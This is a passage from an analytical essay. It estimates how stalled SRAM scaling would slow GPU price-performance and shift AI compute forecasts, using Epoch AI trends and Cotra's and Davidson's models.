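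Suppose SRAM density stays flat from N5 in 2020 to the first limit in 2030, while a new node every two and a half years makes logic 1.56 times as dense, and designers keep the same amount of SRAM per core. The 2030 chip would have 35 percent fewer cores than if SRAM had scaled with logic, assuming SRAM filled 11 percent of the die on N5, or 58 percent fewer if it filled 28 percent. In Epoch AI's formula, this lowers the ceiling by 33 to 55 percent. If core counts kept rising at their old rate, they would also reach the limit about two to three years earlier. These effects are large, but the projection's range for the ceiling spans a factor of ten, and its dates run from 2027 to 2035.

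### How far flat SRAM would slow the old trend

Epoch AI's 2022 trend for all GPUs, with a doubling time of 2.46 years, is the natural one to correct because it covers 2006 to 2021, when new processes still brought smaller SRAM cells. The test below assumes a new node every 2.5 years, a 1.56-fold gain in logic density per node and constant SRAM per unit of compute. According to the area formula, flat SRAM then increases the silicon needed per unit of compute, relative to SRAM that shrinks as fast as logic, by 6 percent per node at an SRAM share of 11 percent and by 16 percent at a share of 28 percent.

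A doubling every 2.46 years is 0.407 doublings a year. A 6 percent loss is 0.086 of a doubling, or 0.034 a year spread over two and a half years. Subtracting the annual loss leaves 0.372 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 years. The same calculation for the higher share gives one every 3.1 years.

| Assumption | Doubling time at an 11 percent SRAM share | Doubling time at a 28 percent SRAM share |
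|---|---|---|
| Original trend | 2.46 years | 2.46 years |
| Test: 1.56 times the logic density every 2.5 years, flat SRAM | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Actual and announced density from N5 to A14 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Test, with the maker adding silicon to make up for lost compute | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The statistical uncertainty in the original trend's doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, so the result for the lower SRAM share falls just inside that range. Epoch AI considers doubling times above 3 years implausible on its data, so 3.1 years would be a noticeable slowdown.

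The test is close to an upper bound for a single node, mainly because it assumes that logic improves faster than it really does. From N5 to A14, due in 2028, logic density should roughly double over eight years, based on MediaTek's and TSMC's figures, whereas the test has it nearly quadrupling over three nodes. If A14's smaller SRAM cell also arrives as announced, the gap between logic and memory grows by a factor of 1.66 in those eight years. This gives the third row of the table. (Slower growth in logic density is bad for price-performance too, of course, but it isn't a cost of flat SRAM.)

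The test also treats everything in a memory block as fixed, although some of the circuits around the cells shrink. It assumes that losing 6 percent of a die's compute reduces the product's value to the buyer by 6 percent, but a maker who can use more silicon can avoid that loss. For a B200 moved to N3E, the extra silicon would add only 0.7 to 1.8 percent to the manufacturing cost, as calculated above, and the doubling time would stay at about 2.5 years.

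The same correction can be made to Davidson's model, which has price-performance doubling five times per doubling of accumulated research spending. With that spending growing at its recent rate of 5 percent, the test's loss would reduce the five doublings to 4.5 at the lower SRAM share and 3.8 at the higher one.

Epoch AI's growth figure of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025 already includes any loss from the SRAM stall, because it comes from chips sold after TSMC's SRAM cell had stopped shrinking. Subtracting 2 to 6 percent would count that loss twice. Most of the growth also came with Blackwell, whose gains did not depend on smaller SRAM cells.

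Even so, 49 percent isn't a safe assumption for the future. Epoch AI still listed it as the current rate in November 2026, but it rests on three years of data and one very successful generation of GPUs. Narrower number formats can also distort estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rate in Huang's law, the popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's progress, is nearly twice their own estimate of GPU progress because it mixes 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones. An error of that kind would affect a forecast far more than flat SRAM would.

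### Spending is the larger driver

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* describes better hardware as playing a "modest role" in the growth of training compute, compared with rising investment. Recent sales data are consistent with this. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to chip spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Spending grew fivefold in two years, while average performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 65 percent of the growth in the computing power that companies bought.

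The next table compares these rates with the loss from the sensitivity test. The figure for algorithms is from Epoch AI's data, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of how Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts turned out.

| Driver | Change per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better training algorithms | 3.0 times | 1.58 |
| Spending on AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 2.2 times | 1.17 |
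| Performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.5 times | 0.62 |
| Flat SRAM, 11 percent share | −2.4 percent | −0.03 |
| Flat SRAM, 28 percent share | −5.7 percent | −0.08 |

At these rates, the computing power bought each year more than triples, so a year's loss from flat SRAM delays that growth by one to two and a half weeks. Making up the shortfall by buying more chips would still have cost $5 billion to $12 billion in 2025.

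Dean expects a similar balance at the leading AI company, with spending on compute growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.4. Companies can also increase the compute used for frontier training by giving a larger share of their chips to one run. Davidson allowed for that share to triple every year until it reaches a limit.

Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were fairly close on spending and price-performance but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year instead of 200. When the analyst John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data, the predicted date of full economic automation moved from 2040 to about 2030.

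But spending can't grow this fast for long, and hardware efficiency will matter more when that growth slows. In Cotra's model, spending on a training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until around 2040, when it nears 1 percent of the largest economy's output, or about $200 billion. After that, spending grows by only 3 percent a year, and cheaper computation accounts for nine-tenths of the growth in physical compute.

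Even so, the effect on the forecast's date is modest. If the test's yearly loss lasted from 2025 to 2050, developers in Cotra's model would have 50–75% less compute in 2050 than without it. At the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, they would need one to three more years to catch up. That delay to her median date of about 2050 is much smaller than the change from updating Davidson's model, which went in the opposite direction.

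A wafer shortage could make the loss matter sooner. In 2025, Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028 and expected packaging and HBM to be the limits instead, but by 2026 N3 wafers were among the tightest constraints. Dean expects limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. Better chips, at 1.35x a year, would then contribute more to compute growth than additional chips. The test's loss would reduce growth in compute by 5 to 11 percent on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2 to 5 percent at recent rates. Chipmakers also couldn't compensate by adding silicon, which is otherwise a cheap remedy, so the full loss of compute per wafer would apply.

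### Whether the loss compounds

The best argument for taking the stall seriously is that the yearly loss should grow. If each unit of compute keeps the same amount of SRAM while its logic shrinks, SRAM takes up more of the die at each node, and the next logic improvement applies to a smaller part of it. The sensitivity test leaves this out because it uses the same SRAM share at every node.

| Nodes after N5 | SRAM share, starting at 11 percent | Compute lost per die | SRAM share, starting at 28 percent | Compute lost per die |
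|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | 6 percent | 38 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 | 23 percent | 14 percent | 49 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 32 percent | 24 percent | 60 percent | 44 percent |
| 4 | 42 percent | 35 percent | 70 percent | 58 percent |

Over these four nodes, or ten years, the average doubling time would be 2.9 years at the lower starting share and 3.6 years at the higher one, instead of 2.7 and 3.1. A unit of compute can never take up less area than its SRAM, so however many nodes follow, denser logic could increase the compute on a die by a factor of at most 9 at the lower share and 3.6 at the higher one. Both limits are far below the million-fold improvement in Cotra's report.

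This argument assumes that designers keep the ratio of SRAM to compute fixed, but they often change it. From the A100 to the B200, Nvidia halved the register and tensor memory available for each multiplication. Designers can also move cache to another die or use narrower formats to fit more numbers into the same memory. If they keep total SRAM per die fixed, they get the full 1.56x gain in compute at every node, and the SRAM share never rises. A designer would be unlikely to keep the ratio fixed if that made the chip 70 percent SRAM. The SRAM cell may also shrink within ten years, if A14 delivers what TSMC has announced.

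If a chip has no memory to spare, changing the ratio means it needs more bandwidth. By the square-root law for matrix multiplication, each node at which SRAM fails to scale raises the bandwidth needed by 25 percent over what it would be if SRAM had scaled too. After four nodes, the chip needs 2.4 times as much. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, bandwidth per dollar has grown by only about 8 percent a year, or 2.2 times in a decade, more slowly than any other part of the hardware. Making up for the missing SRAM with bandwidth could therefore use up ten years of that progress. Today's large GPUs seem to have some spare memory, which would delay the problem.

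A forecast in peak operations per dollar would miss this effect. Dean partly avoids the problem by using memory bandwidth instead to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run, and how fast. For training, he assumes that chips do useful work at 40 percent of their peak speed. A shortage of SRAM would lower that percentage, so a forecaster could account for the stall by reducing it and leave the price-performance trend unchanged.
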